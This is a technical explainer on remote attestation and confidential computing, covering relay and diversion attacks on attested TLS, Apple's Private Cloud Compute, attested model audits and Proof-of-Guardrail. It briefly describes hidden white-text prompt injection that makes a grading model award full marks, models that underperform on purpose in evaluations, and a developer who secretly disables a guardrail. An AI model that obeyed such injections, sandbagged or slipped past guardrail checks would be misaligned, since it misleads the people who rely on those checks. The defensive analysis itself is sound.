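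Banks already keep their most important keys in hardware security modules, which are small computers in protective casings. The better models erase their keys when sensors detect someone opening or drilling into the casing. One of Schneier's readers suggested that protecting a whole system from physical attack would need mechanisms like these, while another called such modules "eyewateringly expensive". For a server running medical statistics, the casing would have to enclose the processor and all its memory while letting heat out. Replacing a failed memory module would trigger the erasure. The hospital would also need proof that the casing was intact, either from inspections or from sensors that report through attestation. It could buy and seal such a server itself and lend it to the firm, but renting one in a neutral data centre would probably be cheaper.

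## Relay attacks with genuine evidence from the wrong machine

In a relay attack, the firm passes off genuine evidence from one machine as evidence about another. This can leave the hardware intact, whereas in the attacks of the last two sections the firm had to break the processor's isolation, a TPM, or the encryption of the server's memory.

Suppose the hospital connects to the firm's server, an ordinary computer with no policy monitor, and sends a nonce. The firm forwards the nonce to a second company, which runs the approved monitor honestly and answers attestation requests from anyone. That company's machine signs evidence containing the nonce, and the firm passes it back. The signature is genuine, the nonce is fresh and the measurement is on the hospital's list, so the hospital sends the data key over the connection it already has open, which ends at the firm's server.

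This simple version of the attack fails if the monitor puts its own public key into the evidence and the hospital encrypts the data key with that public key, as in the exchange described earlier. This protection fails if the matching private key leaves the monitor, or if the protocol ties the evidence to the connection badly, as IDSCP did.

### The cuckoo attack

*Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (Parno, 2008) describes a related problem called the cuckoo attack. A user, Alice, wants to know whether malware has infected the computer in front of her. She connects a small device she trusts, which requests a quote from the computer's TPM. Malware on the computer forwards the request to the TPM in a computer the attacker owns. That second computer has loaded only approved software, and its TPM returns a genuine quote showing this. Alice concludes that her computer is safe and types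 her password, which the malware captures.

The manufacturer's certificate doesn't help Alice. It shows that the signing key belongs to a genuine TPM but not which computer the TPM is in. Parno modelled her reasoning in predicate logic and traced the failure to one rule:

$$\text{CompSaysOn}(c, t) \rightarrow \text{On}(t, c)$$

If computer *c* claims to contain TPM *t*, Alice accepts the claim. When malware makes this claim, her rules imply both that her computer is trustworthy and that it isn't.

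The attack can still work if the computer is disconnected from the network, because the attacker can extract the private key from their own TPM beforehand and give it to the malware, which then imitates that TPM offline. Alice's device could also try to rule out a distant TPM by requiring a fast reply, but TPMs of the time took half a second or more to sign, long enough for light to circle the earth about four times.

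Parno concluded that Alice needs either a direct physical connection to the TPM or authentic information about its key, for example from a barcode the manufacturer puts on the case. He found none of the options fully satisfying. Hospital staff never see the firm's server, so they can't use a port or barcode. The operator certificates and chip registries described earlier serve the same purpose remotely, because someone the hospital trusts vouches for where a particular chip is.

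### Joining attestation to TLS

TLS is the protocol that secures web connections. In its current version, 1.3, the two sides first carry out a handshake:

1. The client sends a nonce and a key share *gˣ*, where *x* is a secret number it has just chosen.
2. The server replies with its own key share *gʸ*. Both sides can now compute *gˣʸ*, which an eavesdropper can't, and they use it to derive keys that encrypt the rest of the handshake.
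3. The server sends its certificate and signs the conversation so far with the certificate's private key. It then sends a message called Finished.
4. Both sides derive the application traffic keys from *gˣʸ* and all the messages up to the server's Finished. These keys protect the actual data.

The certificate shows that the hospital has reached the firm but not what software the firm is running. Attestation shows what software is running on some machine, which may not be the one the hospital has reached. Attested TLS combines the two and has to ensure that both describe the same endpoint. It does this through a field in the evidence that the attested software can fill in. Tying evidence to a connection in this way is called channel binding.

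Designs differ in when they produce the evidence. In Intel's RA-TLS, the enclave creates a key pair before any client connects and obtains evidence containing the public key. This evidence can't include a nonce from the client, so an attacker may be able to replay old evidence. An IETF proposal moved the creation of evidence into the handshake, so that the evidence can include the client's nonce. The third option is to finish an ordinary handshake and then send the evidence over the encrypted connection.

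### Diversion: a genuine TEE in the wrong place

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, AsiaCCS 2026) analyses RA-TLS and the IETF proposal and finds that both allow diversion attacks. In both protocols, the server sends attestation evidence in place of its usual certificate, so the client never verifies the server's identity. An attacker can therefore redirect the connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE.

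In a diversion, the evidence describes the machine at the other end, but the client wanted a different one. Suppose a rival research firm runs the same monitor and diverts the hospital's connection to itself. If the rival's TEE is sound, the monitor still enforces the three reads and the 30-day limit, but the rival's staff receive the study's results. If the rival has fitted an interposer to its server, its staff can take the records too. Sardar and colleagues warn that an attacker could use a single compromised TEE to break the security of every attested TLS connection.

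The hospital could check an ordinary certificate as well as the evidence. That would stop the rival, which doesn't have the firm's certificate key, but the firm could still divert the connection to another of its own machines because it is entitled to use its own certificate.

### Seven ways to bind evidence, and how they failed

In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, accepted at ESORICS 2026, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet examined relay attacks on protocols that produce evidence during the handshake. They used ProVerif, which searches a symbolic model of a protocol for attacks. They started from a version of the protocol with the diversion problem already fixed, so the relay attacks are separate from it.

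In the model, the server is the machine under attestation, and only the server authenticates itself. The attacks don't depend on weak cryptography, and the attestation hardware works correctly. But the attacker may obtain the server's ephemeral private key, which the server uses to sign the handshake. (This is separate from the secret *y* behind its key share.)

The security goal is that evidence should belong to only one connection:

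$$\text{Client}(e, s) \wedge \text{Server}(e, s') \Rightarrow s = s'$$

If the client accepts evidence *e* on a connection with secret *s*, and the server produced *e* on a connection with secret *s′*, the two secrets must be the same. Sardar and colleagues tested this requirement at three levels. At level 1 the secret is *gˣʸ*, at level 2 it is the key that encrypts the client's handshake messages, and at level 3 it is the client's application traffic key. The requirement at level 3 implies the one at level 2, which implies the one at level 1.

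They tried seven values in the evidence's free field, and all seven failed. Four were single items: the client's TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, the early exporter, which both sides compute from the client's first message, and the server's public key. The other three were combinations of these. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026), a March summary of the work, reports that none of the mechanisms analysed achieved even level 1.

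An attacker can defeat binding to the TLS nonce without stealing a key, by forwarding the nonce as in the hospital example. Meta used this binding in Private Processing, its confidential AI service. According to Sardar, the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's system thoroughly but without formal methods, and missed the relay attack.

If the evidence contains the server's public key, the attacker needs the matching private key. Suppose the firm has obtained that key from an honest monitor:

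1. The hospital opens a connection, and the firm replies with a key share that it has chosen itself.
2. The firm forwards the hospital's attestation nonce to the honest monitor and receives genuine evidence containing the nonce and the monitor's public key.
3. The firm passes on the evidence and signs the handshake with the stolen private key.
4. The hospital finds that the signature matches the public key in the evidence, and accepts.
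5. The firm knows the secret behind its own key share, so it can derive the traffic keys and read everything the hospital sends.

The evidence identifies the key that signed the handshake, but not the key that encrypts the data. Binding the evidence to the application traffic key would fix this, but that key depends on every handshake message up to the server's Finished, including the one that carries the evidence, so the hardware would have to sign a value that depends on its own signature. Sardar and his co-authors believe that attestation during the handshake can't reach level 3 on its own without breaking other properties of TLS. They designed a new binding value and a change to the server's signature message that together reach level 2.

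### Attesting after the handshake

Sardar, Fossati and colleagues prefer to produce the evidence after the connection is established. Their *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (2026) proposes using RFC 9261, an existing internet standard that lets a party present further credentials over an established TLS connection and tie them to it. In a relay, the hospital's connection to the firm has different keys from the firm's connection to the honest monitor. The monitor's evidence is bound to its own connection, so the hospital should reject it even if the firm has stolen the signing key. The hospital must withhold the data key until this check is complete.

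A long-running connection needs fresh attestation from time to time anyway, so Sardar and his co-authors argue that attesting during the handshake as well only adds complexity. But the alternative, attesting only after the handshake, is also unfinished. Its proponents were still asking the IETF working group to adopt it in March 2026, and Sardar's talk abstract *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* describes it as still undergoing formal analysis.

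*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called TLSLatch. A program inside the confidential VM reads the server's key share *gʸ* as it is sent and obtains attestation evidence that covers it. A program on the client's side lets the handshake begin but holds back everything after the client's first message until it has checked that evidence against the key share it received. A thief with the server's signing key still can't read the data, because that requires the secret *y*, which is new for each connection and stays inside the VM.

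Sardar and his co-authors argue that evidence must incorporate a shared secret to stop relays, whereas TLSLatch binds the evidence to a public value. Gu and colleagues give a proof that this is enough against an attacker who has only the signing key. The proof assumes that the VM's kernel and TLS software are correct and that *y* never leaves the VM. It doesn't cover TLS's shortcuts for resuming earlier connections, which they disable. On the three client systems they tested, TLSLatch completed small requests in 57 to 66 percent less time than TNG, an existing attested tunnel, when TNG carried a second layer of TLS inside it.

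Gu and colleagues' analysis also shows why the recipient is a difficult adversary. To receive the client's data at a substitute endpoint, an attacker needs the service's credential and either an accepted TEE whose contents the attacker can read or a copy of the secret that the evidence attests to. An outsider has to steal the credential, but the research firm already has it, so the hospital's security depends entirely on the firm being unable to obtain either of the other two.

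### CVE-2026-33697 and the repairs

The public vulnerability record, CVE-2026-33697, concerns Cocos AI, a platform for running AI workloads in confidential VMs. CVEfeed's *CVE-2026-33697* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. The attack it describes requires the ephemeral TLS key. The record rates the severity at 7.5 out of 10. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) includes an assessment that lists no known exploitation and no way to automate the attack, but total technical impact if it succeeds.

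The finders reported the flaw in October 2025, and Cocos AI acknowledged it publicly in February 2026. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, trace what happened next:

| Product or specification | Response by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Advisory for the relay attack in March, and two more for binding flaws in August |
| Proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group | Archived on 22 July |
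| IETF draft for attestation during the handshake | Withdrawn by its authors on 23 July |
| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | Advisory on 29 July, but still vulnerable according to the finders |
| Privasys | Advisories in September, followed by a move to attestation after the handshake |
| Meta's Private Processing | New binding in an updated specification, but still vulnerable according to the finders |

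One of the August flaws was much simpler than a relay with a stolen key. On AMD machines, Cocos AI could accept evidence whose binding field was empty or missing. Edgeless Systems had also made a binding mistake before, in its Constellation product. GitLab's *User data in TPM attestation vulnerable to MITM* (2023) describes how Constellation tied a connection's key to a particular TPM but not to the software state that the TPM had recorded, so a cloud provider's employee with enough privileges could have added their own machine to a customer's cluster.

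A successor to the withdrawn IETF draft, by several of the same authors, changes the binding and adds a second attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues say the new binding still doesn't prevent relays. They accept that the second attestation may prevent them, but see no reason to keep the first if it does.

### How serious is it?

Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS "currently one of the weakest links in the ecosystem" of confidential computing. They base this largely on severity scores, which are 7.5 for the relay flaw, 5.9 for Fabricked and 5.3 for BadRAM. The scores are weak support because TEE.fail, which extracted attestation keys from fully patched servers, has no score.

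Their document reports their own discovery and is an Internet-Draft, which the IETF treats as work in progress. The first version is dated 6 July 2026, and they had reached version 28 by September. Its list of published advisories counts the original Cocos AI flaw three times, as the vendor's advisory, the CVE and an entry in the EU's database. It also includes an advisory about substituted software images in Contrast, a different kind of problem. A second list, of expected vulnerabilities, has scores of up to 10, but the scores are preliminary estimates and many of the flaws are still under review.

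Van Lare (2026), an engineering executive at the vendor Anjuna, accepts the finding in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* but objects to headlines that called confidential computing broken. He argues that one protocol construction failed, not the hardware or remote attestation. He is right, since the finders' model assumes sound hardware, but a sender needs the hardware and the protocol to work together. The distinction is therefore more useful for deciding what to repair than for deciding whether the data was safe.

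Van Lare recommends Anjuna's own pattern, which attests each enclave, gives it a secret if it passes, and uses that secret to set up the connection. He says this defeats diversion because an impostor could not pass attestation. But the other machine in a diversion attack runs the approved software in a genuine TEE, so it could pass. The provisioning step would also have to check which machine it is dealing with. It must also deliver the secret safely, which again requires a key that stays inside the enclave.

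The other main objection is that the attacker needs a key that is hard to steal. Sakurai argues that if a protocol binds evidence to the server's certificate, the attacker must take a private key from inside the TEE, which requires physical access. If so, a certificate showing that the machine is in a guarded data centre would also reduce the risk of a relay. However, his conclusion that theft requires physical access depends partly on his assumption that bugs in the attested program are outside the TEE's responsibility. Checking the chip's identity wouldn't detect the relay itself, because the forwarded evidence comes from the certified chip.

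Sardar and his co-authors list several ways for the key to leak without physical access. An operator might supply it from outside while the program is running, or a bug might expose it. The program might also generate a predictable key. For example, some AMD Zen 5 processors could return poor random numbers while reporting success, though those who found the flaw don't claim that it compromised any particular attested TLS product.

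In the hospital's case, a firm that can extract the TLS key from its own monitor can probably extract the data key the same way, so it doesn't need a relay. The relay matters more when the firm gets only the TLS key, through a brief leak or a careless administrator at another company. As long as the honest monitor keeps using that key, the firm can impersonate it and receive every record the hospital sends, even after the leak has been fixed. Using a new key for each connection, or binding the evidence to a new secret each time, limits the loss to a single connection.

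## Attested AI inference and what it proves about the model

Suppose the hospital's records include doctors' notes, and the research firm wants a language model to extract each patient's diagnoses and treatments from them. The AI company that owns the model won't give the firm the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, because the firm could copy them. If the firm runs the model inside a TEE, the hospital can check which software will handle the notes, and the AI company can keep the weights encrypted until it has made its own check. This arrangement, called attested inference, can also give the hospital evidence of which model produced each answer.

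### Serving a model inside a TEE

Large models are slow on ordinary processors, so operators run them on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. A TEE on the main processor doesn't automatically protect data on the GPU, so NVIDIA's H100 and some of its later GPUs have their own confidential mode. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how an H100 in this mode works with an Intel TDX virtual machine, and NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how the model's owner releases the decryption key. Combining the two accounts gives roughly the following steps.

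1. The firm's host software starts a confidential VM and assigns a GPU to it. The processor measures the VM at launch.
2. The VM and the GPU agree on session keys and encrypt what they send each other, since the connection between them runs through hardware that the firm controls.
3. The GPU produces signed evidence about its firmware and settings, including whether it is in confidential mode. The processor produces separate evidence about the VM.
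4. A verifier compares both with reference values from Intel and NVIDIA.
5. If everything matches, a key broker, which runs outside the VM, sends the model's decryption key into the VM's protected memory.
6. The VM decrypts the model and loads it onto the GPU. The hospital checks the evidence too and sends its notes.

Like the hospital, the AI company now releases a secret to a machine that someone else owns, on condition that the machine runs approved software. But the AI company may be satisfied with a serving program that protects the weights but logs every note, so the hospital has to approve the program separately. The firm that owns the machine worries that the encrypted workload may contain malicious code that attacks the host, a risk NVIDIA also lists.

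The two sets of evidence must describe hardware that is connected. Chantasantitam and colleagues include the GPU's evidence in the data that the processor signs, and the VM's attestation also covers the setup of the encrypted session. If the firm assigns a GPU without a confidential mode, the GPU's evidence is missing and the verifier detects this. But their formal proof treats the VM and GPU as a single unit, so it doesn't address whether the host could swap the GPU later. The link also depends on sound evidence from the processor, which is why the TEE.fail researchers could pass off a GPU in another computer as their own.

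### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to answer AI requests that are too complex for the model on a user's phone or Mac. The user is the sender and Apple is the recipient. Apple owns the servers and, in the original design, also makes their chips.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes evidence that covers all the code on a server. This resembles TPM attestation more than enclave attestation, but Apple has removed much of what makes a whole server hard to vet. The server has no remote shell, debugging tools or general-purpose logging. It can run only code Apple has signed, and nobody can load more code while it is running.

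Most users can't evaluate a measurement, so Apple publishes the measurements in a transparency log, a public list from which it can't remove an entry without detection. The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose measurements match an entry in the log can read it. Apple could still build a version of the server software that records one person's requests, and attest it truthfully, but it would have to leave a public record of that version in the log.

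Apple also committed to publishing the software itself within 90 days of logging it, or when the relevant software update becomes available if that is sooner. A new release may therefore handle requests before outsiders can examine it. A dishonest release would still be risky, because Apple would later have to publish the incriminating software or visibly break its commitment.

Anyone can inspect the published binaries. Apple also offers a virtual version of the server that runs on a Mac, and source code for certain components, including the one that constructs and checks attestations (*Security research on Private Cloud Compute*). The virtual server runs demonstration models, so researchers can study how the software handles data, but not necessarily how Apple's production model behaves. Apple pays up to $100,000 to anyone who runs unattested code on a server and up to $1 million for the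 most serious remote attacks.

Apple promises that the attested software will use personal data only to fulfil the request and will delete it after sending the response. Hardware enforces part of this. The server encrypts its data volume under random keys that it replaces at every reboot and never stores, so nobody can read old files after a restart. Deletion between reboots depends on the inference program, which is meant to erase each request when it finishes. The system also periodically recycles the memory areas that handle user data, in case the program has missed something. Researchers have to read the code to judge whether this works. The security firm Trail of Bits notes in *PCC* (2024) that the promise can hold if Apple uses PCC only to run models, but not if Apple also trains models there, because training retains information from the data.

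AMD and Intel exclude physical attacks from their threat models, but Apple's includes an attacker who can get into a server and extract the data it is processing. Apple photographs the components at high resolution, seals each server with a tamper switch and has an outside observer monitor the checks at the data centre. It also limits what an attacker can gain from a compromised server. Requests carry no information that identifies the user, and they pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's network address. Only a few servers can read each request, so someone who breaks into one server can read a small share of requests but can't choose whose. This suits a service with millions of users, but it would give the hospital little protection if the firm had only one server handling every note.

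### Moving the service to Google's data centres

On 8 June 2026 Apple announced that it would also run PCC on Google Cloud, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). The servers combine Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. Apple makes users the same promises as before, but it now relies on Google's data centers and on hardware from the companies whose TEEs researchers have repeatedly broken.

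Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes several precautions that address the attacks in earlier sections:

- Apple does not rely on the confidential VM alone. It treats the host's firmware and operating system as part of the trusted computing base too, and publishes that software for inspection. This gives up the small trusted base that made TEEs attractive, in exchange for some protection if the VM's isolation fails.
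- An append-only ledger lists all the Google hardware in the service. A stolen key from a server outside the ledger should therefore be useless, much as with the chip registries that followed TEE.fail.
- For components that could leak user data, the attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a forged Intel quote shouldn't be enough.
- A separate confidential VM holds the attested keys and receives no input from outside. A malformed request that takes over the inference program doesn't immediately expose the key that an attacker would need for a relay.

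Apple still decides which software its devices trust, and it says it will publish the binaries, as it does for its own servers. But it was adding these protections gradually during a summer preview, so a user whose request went to Google's servers then may not have had all of them. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the preview was continuing alongside the Apple-silicon service, with an updated security guide due later in the year.

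Other companies have built or proposed similar systems. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model inside a TDX virtual machine. Its public policy lists the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's question). According to Bicakci, Anthropic's published approach to confidential inference adds privacy guarantees for prompts and outputs to this kind of design. Meta's Private Processing (the service with the relay flaw described earlier) and Google's Private AI Compute are two more examples.

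### Attestable Audits: connecting a model to a test result

Evidence that the firm is running a model with a certain hash isn't much use to the hospital by itself. The hospital wants to know how the model behaves, such as how often it puts a patient's name in a summary. It could ask an auditor to test the model, but the AI company won't give the auditor the weights. The auditor doesn't want to reveal the test questions either, because the company could train the model on them. Even if the model passed, the firm could later run a cheaper one.

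Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use TEEs to deal with all three problems.

1. A TEE starts from a published software image, generates a key pair and attests the public key.
2. The AI company and the auditor each check the evidence. The company encrypts its model to the TEE, and the auditor does the same with its test program and questions.
3. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which prevents the model's code or the test program from interfering with the measurements. It outputs one overall score.
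4. The TEE publishes the score in a transparency log, with evidence that links it to the hashes of the model and the test.
5. When the firm wants to serve the model, a new TEE downloads the log entries and includes them in its own evidence. It hashes the model that it receives and shuts down if the hash differs from the audited one.
6. The hospital sends an encrypted note. It receives the answer with fresh evidence that covers the model's hash, the note, the answer and the audit score.

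The hospital can keep this last piece of evidence and show it to a regulator if the answer turns out to be harmful. The checks also catch honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version of a model. According to the text, the audit evidence covers the score, but the printed pseudocode signs only the two hashes and publishes the score next to them. An implementation that followed the pseudocode literally would let an attacker attach a different score to genuine evidence.

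Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, which had no GPU. They used Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion weights, and quantised it, storing each weight less precisely (in about 4 bits) so that the model needed less memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: multiple-choice questions, summaries of news articles, and real users' messages to AI systems. The third benchmark measures how often the model's replies are toxic, and fewer than 2 percent of the user messages were attempts to get around a model's safety rules.

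| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Multiple-choice accuracy | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores (same hourly price as the enclave) | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| GPU, model at higher precision | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

At these speeds the enclave needs about 15 hours to produce 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the GPU about eight minutes. The enclave costs 2.2 times as much per token as the same number of cores without one, and about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the GPU comparison at 21.7 times, but that figure matches their run without an enclave. They expect a version on confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. Even on the prototype, a one-off audit with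 a few hundred short questions is affordable, but extracting diagnoses from a hospital's entire archive would be impractical.

The accuracy column shows a weakness in an optional part of the protocol. A TEE can certify that a quantised model was made from a particular full model, so that the company can have the small version audited and then deploy the large one. The certificate correctly identifies the small model's source, but a score for one version is only an estimate for the other. The two scored 51.4 and 58.9 percent, partly because of the quantisation and partly because of different context sizes. The hospital should insist on an audit of the version that will read its notes.

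The hardware is the other weak point. Schnabl and colleagues rely on memory encryption to stop physical attackers. They say the design would also run on TDX and SEV-SNP, but the TEE.fail attack has since extracted secrets from both. An AI company that audited its model on its own server and stole that server's attestation key could sign any score. Repeating the audit on several kinds of TEE would help, since the hospital could choose which evidence to believe. But each TEE would receive the weights and the questions, so a single broken one could leak them.

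### PAL\*M: evidence about training and long conversations

PAL\*M extends attestation beyond test scores to other operations, including training, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) and whole chat sessions. For each operation, the TEE signs hashes of the inputs and outputs. A fine-tuning record, for example, links the original model, the dataset and the resulting model. The hospital could combine this record with a record of one answer to check that the answer came from a model fine-tuned on an approved medical dataset.

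Training data is often too large for the TEE's protected memory, so the program reads it from the firm's disk in random order. If the TEE hashed the dataset once at the start, the firm could change a record before the program read it. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record *dᵢ* together with its position *i* at the moment of reading, and multiply the results:

$$\text{MSH} = \prod_i h(d_i \,\|\, i)$$

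Here *h* turns a record into a number, and the multiplication uses arithmetic that keeps the product at a fixed size. The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so every honest pass over the data gives the same value. Including the position exposes an attacker who swaps two records.

In tests on TDX with an H100, attesting a single question to Llama-3.1-8B raised the time from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, mostly because the TEE had to hash the model's weights. For a session of 50 questions, the time rose only from 227 to 256 seconds. Attestation would therefore add relatively little time for a hospital that sends its notes in one long session.

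### What the hash does not describe

A hash identifies the weights and the software exactly, but it does not show how the model will behave on untested inputs. A reviewer could predict how the policy monitor will handle such inputs by reading its source code, but nobody can currently do the same with the model's 8 billion weights. The hospital therefore has to rely mainly on tests for what it knows about the model.

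Suppose an auditor runs the model on 500 notes and finds no patient's name in any summary. If those notes are a random sample of the ones the firm will process, the hospital can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 0.6 percent, because

$$(1 - 0.006)^{500} \approx 0.05$$

In 100,000 notes, that still allows up to 600 summaries with a name in them. Even this calculation no longer applies if the firm later processes notes from a different department. A model may also behave differently when tested. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, and the attestation evidence for such an audit would still be valid.

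The same model can score differently from one run to the next because it picks its words partly at random. The three runs without a GPU in the table used the same quantised model, but their accuracy ranged from 48.6 to 52.6 percent. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes a model's identity from an agent's, which also includes its system prompt and the tools it may use. The same weights can also behave differently under another system prompt, so the hospital should require evidence that covers the prompt too.

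Hostile input is harder to deal with. Bicakci's design is for a public agency using a language model to help assess grant applications. The evidence covers the model, the scoring rubric and the application, but an applicant can hide an instruction to award full marks in white text on a white page. The approved model then processes the unaltered application in the approved environment and gives an undeserved score. As Bicakci writes, "Remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision." Bicakci adds a step that strips hidden text and records what it found, but accepts that the problem remains open.

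This limit matters less for a promise such as Apple's, because whether a service stores a request depends on the serving software, which researchers can inspect, and not on what the model writes. If the software returns the answer to the user and erases everything else, an unpredictable model can produce a wrong answer but can't keep the data. The hospital can get the same assurance about its notes if the model only produces text and the summaries go back to the hospital.

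That assurance no longer holds once the model can use tools. If the firm lets the model send e-mail or search the web, the model's output determines where a patient's details go, and no audit covers every note that might prompt the model to send them. Apple extended PCC to Google's servers for tasks that include agentic tool use. The serving software can restrict which tools the model may call, or run a separate safety check on its actions. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses attestation to prove that such a check ran.

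## Proof-of-Guardrail, a proof that a safety check ran

Suppose the research firm now uses an agent that reads the doctors' notes, queries a database and e-mails results to the study's staff. The firm tells the hospital that a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls, blocks any message containing a patient's name. The guardrail runs on the firm's server, so the hospital can't tell whether the firm has switched it off to save money. The firm won't let the hospital inspect the agent because it considers the prompts a trade secret.

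Jin and colleagues designed Proof-of-Guardrail for developers who want to prove such a claim without revealing their agent. Their example is a fictional finance assistant that advertises fact-checked answers. Its developer has disabled the fact-checker and added a hidden prompt telling the agent to recommend the developer's own shares. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites real developers who similarly deceived users by impersonating their own agents for financial gain.

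### The construction

The design splits the software into a public wrapper program *f*, which contains the guardrail *g* and its settings, and the private agent *A*.

1. The developer loads *f* into a TEE, and the hardware records its measurement, *m* = Hash(*f*).
2. The developer passes *A* to *f* as a secret input. *A* arrives after the measurement, so the evidence reveals nothing about it.
3. A user sends an input *x*. The wrapper runs *A*, applies *g* to the input, the tool calls and the output, and produces a response *r*.
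4. The wrapper computes a commitment *d*, a hash that fits only this input and response. The TEE signs it together with the measurement, using the attestation key *k*:

$$d = \text{Hash}(x, r), \qquad \sigma = \text{Sign}_k(m, d)$$

5. The user receives *r* and the evidence *σ*, and can check them offline.

| The user's check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The signature on *σ* traces back to the TEE maker's certificate | The developer invented or edited the evidence |
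| *m* matches the expected measurement of *f* | The developer removed, weakened or replaced the guardrail |
| *d* matches the hash of *x* and *r* | The developer changed the response, or attached evidence from another exchange |

Jin and colleagues simulated three attacks, one on each check. The first altered the guardrail's code, the second a byte of the evidence, and the third the response. Verification caught all three. Hashes and signatures should catch such changes, so the result mainly confirms that the implementation works. None of the attacks tested whether the guardrail makes good decisions.

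### The experiment with OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an AI agent that users often give broad permissions. Jin and colleagues ran OpenClaw agents in AWS Nitro Enclaves, the Amazon TEE that Schnabl and colleagues used for model audits. Inside the enclave, a small proxy server was the only route from the agent to a language model, and the guardrail screened everything that passed through it.

The paper tests two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 is a language model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and the paper tests it on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and an AI system. Loki is a fact-checking tool, tested on factual questions.

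| Step | Without a TEE | In the enclave | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Agent's response, ToxicChat | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Agent's response, factual questions | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

Most of the delay arises because an enclave has no network connection of its own and must send its traffic through its host server. The reported average overhead of 34 percent matches the two ToxicChat rows, but all four rows average about 30 percent. Generating the evidence takes about 98 milliseconds and checking it takes 5. The choice of guardrail affects the user's wait far more than the enclave does, since Loki needs 16 seconds even on an ordinary server.

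The hourly cost was 18.5 times that of a small ordinary instance (a rented virtual server). AWS charges nothing extra for enclaves, so the difference comes from renting a server large enough to set aside some processor cores and memory for the enclave. A developer who already rents a server with enough spare capacity would pay little more.

The developer rents this hardware and has no physical access to it, so attacks like TEE.fail are much harder than they would be on the research firm's own premises. But the user has to trust Amazon instead. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) points out that AWS owns both the attestation key and the infrastructure, so if AWS is compromised or dishonest, the evidence is worthless. With SGX in a rented data centre, Intel holds the key and a different company runs the machines.

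### Mistakes a user can make

In the chat demonstration, the agent can add a summary to its answer saying that the TEE has been verified. This summary is ordinary text, so an agent with no TEE could print the same words. To confirm the claim, the user has to request the full evidence and check it with separate software.

Under the instructions on the project's page, users compare only one measurement, PCR2. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, PCR2 covers the application, PCR1 covers the Linux kernel and startup files, and PCR0 covers the whole image. A user who checks only PCR2 could therefore accept the approved guardrail running on an altered kernel, which could change what the guardrail does in memory. Trail of Bits recommends checking all three.

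As with the policy monitor, someone other than the developer should rebuild *f* from its source code to confirm the expected measurement. AWS says this requires fixed versions of every dependency and a build process that leaves out timestamps and other details that vary between builds. AWS supplies some of the software in an enclave image ready-made. Trail of Bits compared copies of two of these programs from three official sources and found that none of the hashes matched, so a careful reviewer would have to examine the differences by hand.

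The demonstration also departs from the construction in one important way, because its commitment covers only the response:

$$d = \text{Hash}(r)$$

The evidence then shows that the agent produced the response under the guardrail, but not which question it was answering. Suppose one user asks about a normal dose of a painkiller, and the agent correctly replies, "Yes, that dose is safe." The developer could show this reply, with valid evidence, to someone who asked about ten times the dose.

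Including *x* in the hash would prevent this, but the developer could still ask a likely question in advance and save a favourable answer. The example evidence on the project's page has a timestamp but no nonce, which AWS's *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document* describes as the defence against reuse for a related Amazon product. Even with a nonce, the developer could generate twenty answers on the spot and deliver the one they like best. Grigor and colleagues accept this limit in their own system, which proves that an output is genuine but can't stop the host from suppressing other outputs.

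Another problem for the hospital is that the evidence arrives with the response, after the agent has read the notes. The prototype doesn't keep the user's messages secret from the developer, and Jin's *ClawGuard* lists end-to-end encryption as future work. The hospital would need to check the enclave first and encrypt the notes to a key generated inside it, as in the exchange described at the start. Otherwise the firm could give the same notes to another agent that has no guardrail.

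### Models outside the enclave

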